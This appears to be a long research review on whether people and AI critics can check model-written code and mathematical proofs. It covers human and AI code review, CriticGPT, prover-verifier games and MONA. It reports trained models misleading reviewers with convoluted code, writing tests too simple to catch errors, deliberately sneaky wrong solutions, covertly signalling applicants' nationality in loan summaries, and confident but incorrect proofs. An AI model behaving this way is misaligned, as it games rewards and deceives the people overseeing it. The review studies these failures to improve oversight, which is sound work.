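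The reviewers' stated confidence is hard to interpret because of how the researchers paid them. A correct verdict earned $9 if the reviewer claimed to be certain and $4 at 75% confidence. A wrong one earned $1 and $2 respectively, and "unsure" always earned $2. A reviewer who had no idea whether a program was right could expect

0.5 × $9 + 0.5 × $1 = $5

by claiming certainty, compared with $3 at 75% confidence and $2 for admitting the truth. Wen and colleagues did this deliberately to discourage "unsure" verdicts. Even so, after training it was mainly verdicts at 75% confidence that became more common among the wrong programs reviewers accepted. The reviewers probably had real doubts about these programs but couldn't find anything wrong with them.

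### Code that misled by being hard to read

Wen and colleagues print several pairs of wrong programs, each with one from before the training and one from after. In their main example, the original model put the decision about each query in a short function called "check", where reviewers could easily find the error. The trained model's program used nested loops and conditions instead of a separate function. Reviewers struggled to follow it and resorted to writing tests, all of which the program passed.

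Yet the program the reviewers accepted passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests, while the one they rejected passed 58.3%. Both were wrong, since a correct program has to pass every test. The table compares this pair with three others.

| How the reviewer caught the original program | Full tests passed, original | Full tests passed, trained | Reviewer's tests passed, trained |
|---|---|---|---|
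| Found the error in "check" | 58.3% | 26.8% | All |
| Noticed a missing condition | 58.1% | 32.6% | All 3 |
| First test failed | 34.2% | 44.7% | All 3 |
| First test failed | 0% | 26.8% | All 4 |

In the last two pairs, the trained model's program did better on the full set as well, so the training didn't simply make programs worse. The reviewers' tests were a poor sample of what the programs had to handle, however. If the four tests in the last pair had been a random selection from the full set, a program that passes 26.8% of them would have passed all four with a probability of only about

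0.268⁴ ≈ 0.5%

The researchers chose these examples to illustrate the problem, so we can't tell from them how often it happened. But they show that a reviewer's tests can be much easier than the full set.

The trained model may have learned to write programs that handle small, ordinary inputs because it had no incentive to handle the rest. This is a simpler explanation than Wen and colleagues' description of the model as hacking the reviewers' tests. The model had never seen those tests, and nothing suggests that it recognized a reviewer's input and gave a special answer. Its programs were a real but limited improvement, and they would mislead anyone who checks only small, ordinary inputs.

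The reviewers also often began by looking for lines that might fail in unusual cases, a shortcut that stopped working with the trained model. In one problem, the program had to determine whether a cinema clerk who starts with no money can give everyone in a line the right change. The original model's program checked the bills of the two previous customers even for the first person in line, and the reviewer spotted the error. The trained model's program first checked that there were enough earlier customers, and it passed all five of the reviewer's tests even though it was still wrong.

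Across the sample, the trained model's wrong programs had fewer helper functions (short, named blocks of code like "check") and higher cyclomatic complexity, a count of the separate paths through a program. This seems to contradict the research on fluency, in which people are, if anything, more likely to believe a statement that is easy to read. The difference is probably that a code reviewer can look for mistakes, which are easier to find in clear code, while someone who reads that Osorno is in Chile and can't look it up has to rely mostly on a feeling. If reviewers accept a program unless they find something wrong with it, a wrong program is more likely to pass when its code is hard to read.

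The researchers never gave reviewers both a clear and a confusing version of the same faulty program, so we can't tell how much of the increase in false positives came from unreadable code and how much from passing the easy tests. The two probably reinforced each other, because reviewers who couldn't follow the code had to rely on their tests, and the training had made those tests less informative.

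### Did length limits make the code dense?

The researchers who re-analyzed the reading task also found milder versions of the same faults in the training code for the programming task. The code cut off any problem description longer than 384 tokens, which affected roughly a third of the problems. It also limited the model's programs to 384 tokens. A program that ran over the limit would be incomplete and would probably fail, so training favored compact code whether or not it confused anyone. The model may also have added conditions to cover possible requirements in the missing parts of the descriptions.

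This could explain some of the loss of readability, since helper functions take up space and a strict length limit discourages them. It is less clear why a length limit would increase the number of paths through a program, although the missing descriptions might. The critics said they would be somewhat surprised if these faults accounted for most of the effect, but they did not repeat the training without the faults.

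The length limits probably don't explain the whole increase in false positives. As in the reading task, Wen and colleagues also trained a version rewarded only for correct work, in this case programs that passed every test. It wrote more correct programs, the false positive rate rose much less, and reviewers' confidence matched their accuracy better. If this version had the same length limits, which seems likely, the weak reward must have contributed to the larger increase.

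The criticism weakens the programming result less than the reading result, because most of the problem descriptions were complete and the reward came from running the program. But a rule that imitated hurried reviewers set the reward, so the experiment doesn't show what effect training on real human verdicts would have had. It is more relevant to developers who train a model against a small set of automatic tests and then have people check the results with similar tests.

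### Mistakes in code that reads well

Before this experiment, researchers had mostly worried that well-written programming answers could mislead readers. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) found incorrect information in 52% of the answers that the free version of ChatGPT gave to 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers help each other. Twelve programmers then compared some of ChatGPT's answers with answers by people, and failed to recognize 39% of the incorrect ones. All twelve had tested code from at least one answer.

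Seven participants said they had believed wrong answers because the explanations seemed logical and insightful and the solutions were thorough and easy to read. Research on fluency would predict this, but the evidence is people's own accounts of why they were misled. Kabir and colleagues didn't test whether the same wrong answers would have fooled fewer people if badly written. The model is also long out of date, so its error rate is only of historical interest.

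In Li, Treude and Turel (2025), *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?*, 173 programmers tried to solve a problem and then received an AI-written solution, with or without explanatory comments. Those who saw comments ended up with programs more similar to the AI's, whatever their expertise. This shows that comments make people more likely to use code, but not that they lead people to use code they shouldn't, since the comments may well have helped them understand the solution.

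*The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026) tests complexity most directly. Its 385 participants reviewed either simpler or more complex code and decided whether to accept a proposed revision, which was sometimes wrong. They accepted wrong revisions more often when the code was complex. This supports the idea that Wen's reviewers missed errors partly because the code was hard to follow, and the result doesn't depend on how anyone trained a model.

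The researchers also told some participants that a person had written the revision and others that an AI had, but this made no clear difference. However, when *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners about reviewing proposed software changes, 65% said they initially trusted AI-written changes less than human-written ones. 44% said they would block an AI-written change if they still had doubts at the end of a review, compared with 19% for a human-written one. The results may differ because people overstate how careful they are, or because a label in an experiment matters less than a colleague's name on a real project.

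The survey also suggests that reviewers are relying on different evidence when the code is AI-written. For AI-written changes, 55% said that reasoning through the critical cases themselves would be enough for approval, compared with 29% for human-written changes. Fewer said that test coverage would be enough for AI-written changes than for human-written ones. Since wrong programs passed the tests of Wen's reviewers, this is sensible as long as the code is clear enough to reason about.

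### Checking the tests instead of the code

Some researchers have proposed that people review a short statement of what a program should do instead of the program itself. An *assertion* is a statement of this kind that a computer can check, for example that a function's output must be in ascending order. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) asked 86 Python programmers to judge whether model-written assertions were correct. The participants accepted 74% of the correct assertions but also 51% of the incorrect ones, although the assertions were often a single line long.

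One of the functions returns the numbers that two lists have in common, listing each number once. Given the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], it should return a single 1. The incorrect assertion had the function returning 1 twice, because the first list contains it twice. Only 10% of participants who saw this assertion noticed that it was wrong, while 92% recognized the correct assertion for the same function.

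Participants were about equally confident whether they were right or wrong, at roughly 4 on a scale from 0 to 5. Those who caught an incorrect assertion took 123 seconds on average, while those who accepted one took 97. This doesn't prove that more time would have helped, because people who suspect an error may take longer to confirm it. In a follow-up, ten programmers who thought aloud relied at least partly on intuition in 12 of 50 judgments, and seven of those 12 were wrong.

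Complexity did not explain why incorrect assertions were harder to judge. But the incorrect assertions were only slightly more complex than the correct ones, so this is much weaker evidence about complexity than the experiment with 385 participants. Programmers with more experience were no more accurate than those with less.

Kaufman and colleagues gave most of the assertions a plain-English explanation, expecting this to help. Overall, the explanations made no difference to accuracy. But when an explanation left out part of what the assertion required, participants were less accurate than with an exact explanation and more confident than with no explanation (4.25 against 3.99). Incomplete explanations may be easier to understand because they omit the difficult part.

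Beginners have an even harder time. In *I Would Have Written My Code Differently* (2025), students showed that they understood model-written code in only 52 of 160 tasks, and did much worse when the code was wrong. They may have assumed that the code did what the problem asked, which would have led them to predict the wrong output when it didn't.

### Critiques from other models

A critique gives the reviewer something to check because it points to a specific place where the code may fail, whereas an explanation restates what the code is supposed to do. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a version of GPT-4 to write such critiques. They paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and describe each bug. The same programmers then rated several critiques of the altered code, and the researchers used these ratings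 to train the critic with RLHF. Because the raters already knew about a real bug, a critique that sounded good but missed it was less likely to impress them.

The researchers compared the critic, CriticGPT, with contractors who had a median of five years' experience with Python and took about 50 minutes per review. On code containing ChatGPT's own errors, raters preferred CriticGPT's critique to a contractor's in 63% of comparisons. In 60% of comparisons, they preferred critiques by contractors who had CriticGPT's help to critiques by contractors working alone. CriticGPT also caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did.

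CriticGPT also raised more false alarms. A critique that makes more claims is more likely to include the real bug, but also trivial complaints and bugs that don't exist. In one example, CriticGPT correctly warned that users could bypass a check meant to keep them inside a safe folder, but then exaggerated the importance of several minor points. Contractors who received its critiques often deleted some of the comments. Contractors working with CriticGPT invented fewer problems than CriticGPT alone, but more than contractors without it.

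CriticGPT also found mistakes in answers that people had already approved. McAleese and colleagues had it review ChatGPT training examples that one contractor had rated flawless. When it reported a problem, a second contractor read the critique, and in 24% of cases found that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When second contractors checked flawless-rated answers without a critique, they gave similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time. The two figures aren't fully comparable, since the first covers only answers that CriticGPT had criticized. Developers use ratings like these to train models, so catching even some of the mistakes could matter.

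The experiment most like Wen's had the least encouraging result. McAleese and colleagues gave contractors 20 minutes to choose between two solutions to a hard competition problem, only one of which passed all the tests. Giving them critiques of both solutions did not significantly improve their choices. The critic was an early version and the contractors couldn't run the code, so a better critic or a chance to test its claims might have helped. The researchers suspect that the bugs were too hard for the critic to find. It had written one critique of each solution, whereas the researchers had needed many attempts from ChatGPT to find solutions that were so hard to tell apart.

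### False alarms

Newer models know far more about programming, but researchers still find that they object to correct code. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) tested 12 AI reviewers on pairs of computer hardware descriptions, in which one version worked and the other had a bug. The reviewers' main failing was rejecting correct versions. On a set of hard pairs, the best reviewer was right about both versions 77% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found the same tendency, and that more elaborate instructions could make it worse.

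The share of a reviewer's warnings that are false alarms depends on how often the code is wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI reviewer flags 80% of faulty programs and 20% of correct ones. If 40 of 100 programs are faulty, it flags 32 faulty programs and 12 correct ones, so 73% of its warnings are justified. If only 10 are faulty, it flags 8 faulty programs and 18 correct ones, so 31% are justified. As models write better code, a larger share of the same reviewer's warnings will be false, and people may start to ignore them.

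Programmers already don't act on many AI review comments. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) examined 278,790 review conversations on public software projects and found that developers adopted 16.6% of the code changes AI agents suggested, a significantly lower rate than for suggestions by people. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026) cites an earlier finding that 60–70% of comments by language models remained unresolved. These comments weren't necessarily all false alarms, since a developer can agree with a comment and still decide that the change isn't worth making.

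Adding a second model as a reviewer doesn't remove the need for a person either. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) combined reviews from different models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. According to an automatic comparison, the models together found 56.7% of the errors planted in code and data analyses. They also reported errors that weren't there.

Models can help people write more tests, which would address the weakness in Wen's experiment more directly. But those tests can be wrong too. In *Unit Testing Past vs. Present* (2025), 30 participants who tested a program with a language model's help wrote 153 tests that failed on the version without planted defects, about five each. In an earlier experiment, 48 people working by hand wrote 130 such tests, fewer than three each. Someone has to investigate every failure to find out whether the program or the test is wrong.

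In practice, there may be no human reviewer. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) studied 33,596 changes that AI agents proposed to popular software projects. Of those with a recorded review, about 59% were reviewed only by other agents, although some maintainers may have looked at the code without leaving a comment.

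## Mathematical solutions graded step by step

A person who can't judge a long solution as a whole may still be able to check it line by line. This should leave less room for fluency and polish to mislead, because the judge has to assess every line instead of relying on a general impression. Researchers have tested this mainly in mathematics, where solutions divide naturally into steps and many problems have a known answer.

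### Labeling each step

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) compared two ways of training a reward model for mathematics. *Outcome supervision* trains the model on whether each solution reached the right final answer, while *process supervision* trains it on people's judgments of the individual steps. The OpenAI researchers had a version of GPT-4 write solutions to hard math problems and asked people to label each step. Labelers marked a step neutral if it was correct, reasonable in context and easy to verify, positive if it also made progress toward the solution, and negative otherwise.

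One of the problems asks for the numerator of a fraction equal to 2/5 whose denominator is 7 less than 3 times the numerator. The answer is 14. The table shows an invented solution with the labels it should receive.

| Step | Correct? | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Let the numerator be x, so the denominator is 3x − 7. | Yes | Positive |
| The fraction equals 2/5, which is the same as 4/10. | Yes | Neutral |
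| Since x/(3x − 7) = 2/5, cross-multiplying gives 5x = 2(3x − 7). | Yes | Positive |
| Expanding the right-hand side gives 5x = 6x − 7. | No | Negative |
| Therefore x = 7. | Follows from the false step | None |

All five lines read equally well. The fourth is false because 2(3x − 7) is 6x − 14, and the last line follows logically from a false equation. The remark about 4/10 is true, but nothing later in the solution uses it.

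Labelers had to judge both whether a step was correct and whether it was useful. They could judge correctness from that step and the ones before it, but usefulness depended on what came next, so they had to predict it, as reviewers of research proposals do. Early in the project, Lightman and colleagues let a solution continue from a neutral step when no positive one was available. Many solutions then got stuck in long runs of reasonable statements that made "frustratingly slow progress."

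Even correctness is hard to define for a single step. *Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) points out that earlier work had no formal definition, and proposes counting a step as correct if at least one correct solution contains it. The remark about 4/10 would count as correct, since the solution can still reach the right answer. This definition assumes that any incorrect step leads to a wrong answer, but two mistakes can cancel out. In *AutoPRM* (2024), annotators looked for the first serious error, and every step after it counted as incorrect. Lightman's labelers avoided the question by stopping at the first negative step.

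### Convincing solutions with wrong answers

The full training set had about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. Obvious mistakes would have taught the reward model little, so Lightman and colleagues mostly chose solutions that it rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer. In the main phase of the project, only 13% of the solutions reached the right answer, yet labelers judged 74% of the steps correct. Someone who judged such a solution by its general quality would find much of it good.

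Grading by steps can stop the good steps from making up for a bad one. The reward model estimated the probability that each step was correct, and the researchers multiplied these probabilities to score the whole solution. If it gives each of ten steps a probability of 0.95, the solution scores

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

If it gives one of them only 0.2, the score falls to

0.95⁹ × 0.2 ≈ 0.13

An average would have fallen only from 0.95 to 0.875. But if the false step looks correct and also gets 0.95, the solution scores 0.60, the same as a correct one. Multiplying the scores therefore penalizes an error more than averaging does, but only if the judge suspects the error.

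When the resulting reward model picked the best of many solutions to each problem, 78.2% of its choices on 500 test problems were right. On 234 questions from recent exams, the figure was 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for the model trained on outcomes and 61.3% for choosing the most common answer. The two reward models had learned from different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues also trained smaller ones on identical solutions, using the large reward model in place of human labelers. Process supervision still did better than outcome supervision. According to research discussed in *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025), later reward models of this kind typically failed on harder problems and did worse than language models that critiqued each step in words.

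None of this shows whether grading by steps protects people from surface cues. Lightman's "convincing" solutions were ones that a reward model had scored highly, and nobody measured how often they fooled a person. The labelers also knew the right final answer, so they could usually see that a solution was wrong before they looked for the error. The programmers who rated critiques of code with a known bug had a similar advantage, which people judging unfinished work don't have.

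### Training models to be easy to check

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tested people who had little time and did not have the correct answer. The researchers first trained a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school math problems and rewarded it only for correct answers. The model became much more accurate, but its solutions grew longer, solved the same problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible, even when the answer was right.

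People had 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was correct. They became slower and less accurate as the model received more of this training. According to OpenAI's summary of the study, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), they made nearly twice as many errors on the highly trained model's solutions. The decline was largest on problems the model couldn't reliably solve, where checking matters most.

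In Wen's reading experiment, the model rewarded only for correct answers misled people less than the other models did, but often left them unsure. In both studies, a reward for correctness alone did not depend on how clearly the model wrote. Unclear writing is less likely to persuade people of something false, but it also makes errors harder to find.

Kirchner and colleagues then tried to train for accuracy and clarity together, with a large model called the *prover* and a much smaller one called the *verifier*. Each round of training had two stages:

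- The verifier practiced telling right solutions from wrong ones, using problems with known answers.
- The prover wrote solutions in one of two roles. In the "helpful" role it earned a high reward for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and in the "sneaky" role for incorrect ones that did.

The verifier then trained on the sneaky solutions in the next round. The researchers wanted the prover to give correct solutions that the verifier accepts (*completeness*) and the verifier to reject every wrong solution, including those written to fool it (*soundness*). In practice, they could only come close to these two goals.

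In this setup the verifier gets feedback on the cases that fooled it, which judges of partial work usually lack. If wrong solutions succeed by looking tidy, the next verifier sees many tidy wrong solutions and can learn to discount tidiness. OpenAI shows two of the sneaky prover's answers to a problem in which Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, which makes him 45. In an early round, the prover multiplied 5 by 9 and got 36. In a later round, it calculated Shawna's age as 3 × 5 = 15 and her father's as 5 × 15 = 75. The later arithmetic is right, so a reader who checks only the arithmetic will miss that the prover made Shawna five times as old as Aliya instead of three.

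Helpful solutions were mostly right and sneaky ones mostly wrong, so if the two roles had different styles, the verifier could also have learned to score solutions by their style rather than their mathematics. By the end of the first round, a very small model could tell the two roles apart almost perfectly. In the last round it did no better than guessing, so easily detected differences in style had largely disappeared.

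Kirchner and colleagues collected 15,983 verdicts from 75 people, who saw equal numbers of right and wrong solutions and were not told whether their verdicts were correct. Over the rounds, people became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's work. By the end they judged it about as well as the original model's solutions, although the prover had become much more accurate. The evidence that the sneaky solutions became harder to catch is weaker. It comes from a pilot study in which ten people saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the results.

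However, a small model isn't automatically a good stand-in for a hurried person. Solutions became hard to read when the verifier was as large as the prover or about 10,000 times smaller (measured by the computing power used in training). The method worked with verifiers between these extremes. It requires problems with known answers, and the researchers tried it on only one set of fairly easy ones.

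### The cost of clarity

Training for clarity raised accuracy about half as much as training for correctness alone. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, report that 60% of solutions were correct with the former and 80% with the latter. Kirchner and colleagues call this a *legibility tax* and suggest that having one model solve the problem and another rewrite the solution for readers may avoid it.

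Working with Llama 2 7B, Kim and Lee trained a solver for accuracy. They then trained a "translator" to keep the solver's answers but rewrite its solutions in a form that a small verifier could check.

| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| One model trained for both accuracy and clarity | 22.3% |

The translator barely reduced accuracy. But Kim and Lee did not test whether people found its solutions easier to check, and they acknowledge that the single model may have done badly partly because it could not reason before writing its solution.

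A translator that keeps the solver's answer also has to write up the solver's mistakes. If training rewarded the translator simply for convincing the verifier, it would learn to make wrong answers look right. Kim and Lee therefore rewarded a translation of a wrong answer less when it was strongly convincing than when it was mildly convincing. They could do this because they knew the right answers, but developers often won't know them for the problems where they most need help with checking.

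### Rewarding a step for its expected worth

For longer tasks, developers have to decide whether to reward a step for what it leads to or for how promising it looks. Ordinary reinforcement learning takes later results into account, so a model can learn to take a step because it makes later rewards easier to get. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose cutting this connection. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval." The two methods choose each step to maximize different totals:

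ordinary training: reward now + expected later rewards

MONA: reward now + an overseer's forecast of how much the step will help

The forecast can look far ahead, but it must not depend on what actually happens after the step.

In one experiment, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program that had to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but far too simple. It earned high rewards, but its programs did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. Under MONA, the model wasn't rewarded for writing tests that made the program easier to write. It earned less measured reward but wrote better programs. This didn't depend on the overseer noticing that the tests were too simple.

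In another experiment, a model summarized loan applications without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on each loan from the summary alone. In the data, nationality perfectly predicted the right decision. With ordinary training, but not with MONA, the model learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its summaries, describing the same finances more favorably for some applicants than for others.

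MONA is much less help against a single step that merely looks good. Suppose, with invented numbers, that step A is worth 5 points and the overseer forecasts 5. Step B is worth only 2, but its persuasive explanation leads the overseer to forecast 6. MONA then rewards B more, and no later result corrects the mistake. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a model still has an incentive to make a human rater expect good results, and they warn that letting it explain its steps could make this kind of reward hacking more likely. An overseer can also undervalue a good step. They cite a move by the Go program AlphaGo in 2016 that top players first took for a blunder and later recognized as brilliant. An overseer would probably have given it a low forecast.

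Waiting for the outcome protects a judge against steps that only look promising, as in the shopping experiment where chatbots learned from hindsight feedback. But it also leaves the judge open to plans that exploit a flawed measure of the outcome. When Farquhar and colleagues based the loan overseer's approval on a simulated outcome, the model went back to hinting at nationality. Developers can protect against such plans by using forecasts instead, but the forecasts need to be good, and experts' early scores for research proposals did little to predict how the projects turned out.

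None of these experiments used human overseers. Language models supplied the ratings in the programming and loan tasks. In a third task, a simple grid puzzle, the researchers calculated the forecasts from a policy they knew to be good. MONA could still work reasonably well after they added random errors to those forecasts. That is encouraging, but errors from fluency or confidence aren't random, and a model can learn to cause them.

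### Experts read model-written proofs

Research mathematics is a harder test, because a proof may depend on one step that only a few specialists can check. In February 2026, the organizers of the First Proof project published ten problems that mathematicians had solved but not yet published, and invited anyone to try them with AI. In their own trial, described in *First Proof* (2026), they asked ChatGPT 5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think for complete and rigorous answers. According to The Sociable, a technology news site, the models confidently produced proofs for all ten problems, but experts who reviewed them found only two correct.

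AI companies also misjudged some proofs. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that OpenAI thought at least five of its ten attempts were probably correct, but that experts found an error in one it had been confident about. Scientific American reported that experts began to question several credible-looking solutions almost as soon as they could read them. Nobody formally graded this round, so we can't tell how often a convincing proof was wrong.

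The second round, in June, was more careful. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested four AI systems on ten new problems. About 30 specialists refereed the 39 solutions without knowing which system had written them, and at least two referees read each one. The editors rated five solutions essentially flawless, asked for minor revisions to 12 and major revisions to three, and rejected the other 19. Seven of the ten problems had at least one solution that passed.

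Good writing was a poor guide to these verdicts, as some of the clearest cases show.

| Solution | How it read | What the referees found | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, problem 8 | Generally lucid | The crucial step was missing | Reject |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, problem 5 | Presented as a complete proof | It misstated a published result at the key point | Reject |
| UCLA's system, problem 4 | Wordy, with many trivial proofs | It proved a weaker theorem that didn't help | Reject |
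| UCLA's system, problem 6 | Hard to check line by line | The proof was correct and complete | Essentially flawless |
| UCLA's system, problem 7 | Far too long, with an undefined key term | The argument was correct | Minor revisions |

To limit the influence of style, the organizers told referees that a correct and comprehensible solution should get no worse than "minor revisions," however badly it was written. Referees still found it hard to apply this rule when a proof had a gap, because they had to decide whether another specialist could obviously fill it. Scientific American called this threshold "somewhat murky."

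Referees repeatedly complained that the systems worked out routine parts in great detail and passed over the hardest ones. The solution to problem 8 covered easy material at length, then treated the crucial step in one vague paragraph that appealed to standard arguments and cited important but irrelevant works. This is a problem for step-by-step grading, because almost every line would earn a good label and the gap would take up only a line or two. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), which compares AI and human proofs of propositions from Euclid, mentions similar complaints about AI proofs that dwell on trivial details.

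The rejected solution to problem 5 cited a theorem as if it held for every starting point, when it holds only for almost every one (the exceptions have probability zero). The proof depended on that difference, and Abouzaid and colleagues say a non-expert would have had trouble finding the error. In another case, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited an earlier paper for a theorem that amounted to the statement it had to prove, but the paper contained no such theorem. All three referees noticed, but someone who checked only whether each step followed from the one before would have missed it.

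So these experts could often see past a good presentation. But several of them compared the solutions with the human proof, which referees of a new result can't do. The organizers also didn't ask non-specialists to judge the same solutions, and they didn't check the experts' verdicts against an independent standard.

Automatic screening can reduce the number of bad proofs that reach experts. In *QED* (2026), an AI verifier based on GPT-5.5 accepted 17 of 214 candidate proofs of research results, and specialists working with the project accepted all 17. This is a good result, but the sample is small. If one in ten of the proofs such a verifier accepts were wrong, all 17 would still be correct about 17% of the time (0.9¹⁷). The result also doesn't show how many correct proofs the verifier rejected.

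### Proofs that a computer checks

A proof checker is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules from the axioms, definitions and results already proved, so style cannot affect its verdict. Someone first has to write the proof in a formal language, where a phrase like "by standard arguments" cannot replace a step. The misstated theorem in problem 5 would have failed this check, because the checker would have had only the weaker, correct version. The invented theorem would also have failed, unless the author had listed it as an assumption.

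*From Solvers to Research* (2026) explains that a computer-checked proof establishes a formal result under stated assumptions, and that we need separate evidence that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended. People still have to judge whether it does. Reading one statement is far less work than reading a long proof, but people can still miss an error in it, as programmers did with one-line assertions. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* proposes formally checking the individual steps of ordinary solutions, which would require translating each step faithfully.

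A proof checker also can't show whether a correct step is worth taking. It would accept the remark that 2/5 equals 4/10, as well as a formal proof of the weaker theorem that UCLA's system offered for problem 4. Mathematicians still have to predict whether a partial proof will lead to a complete one.
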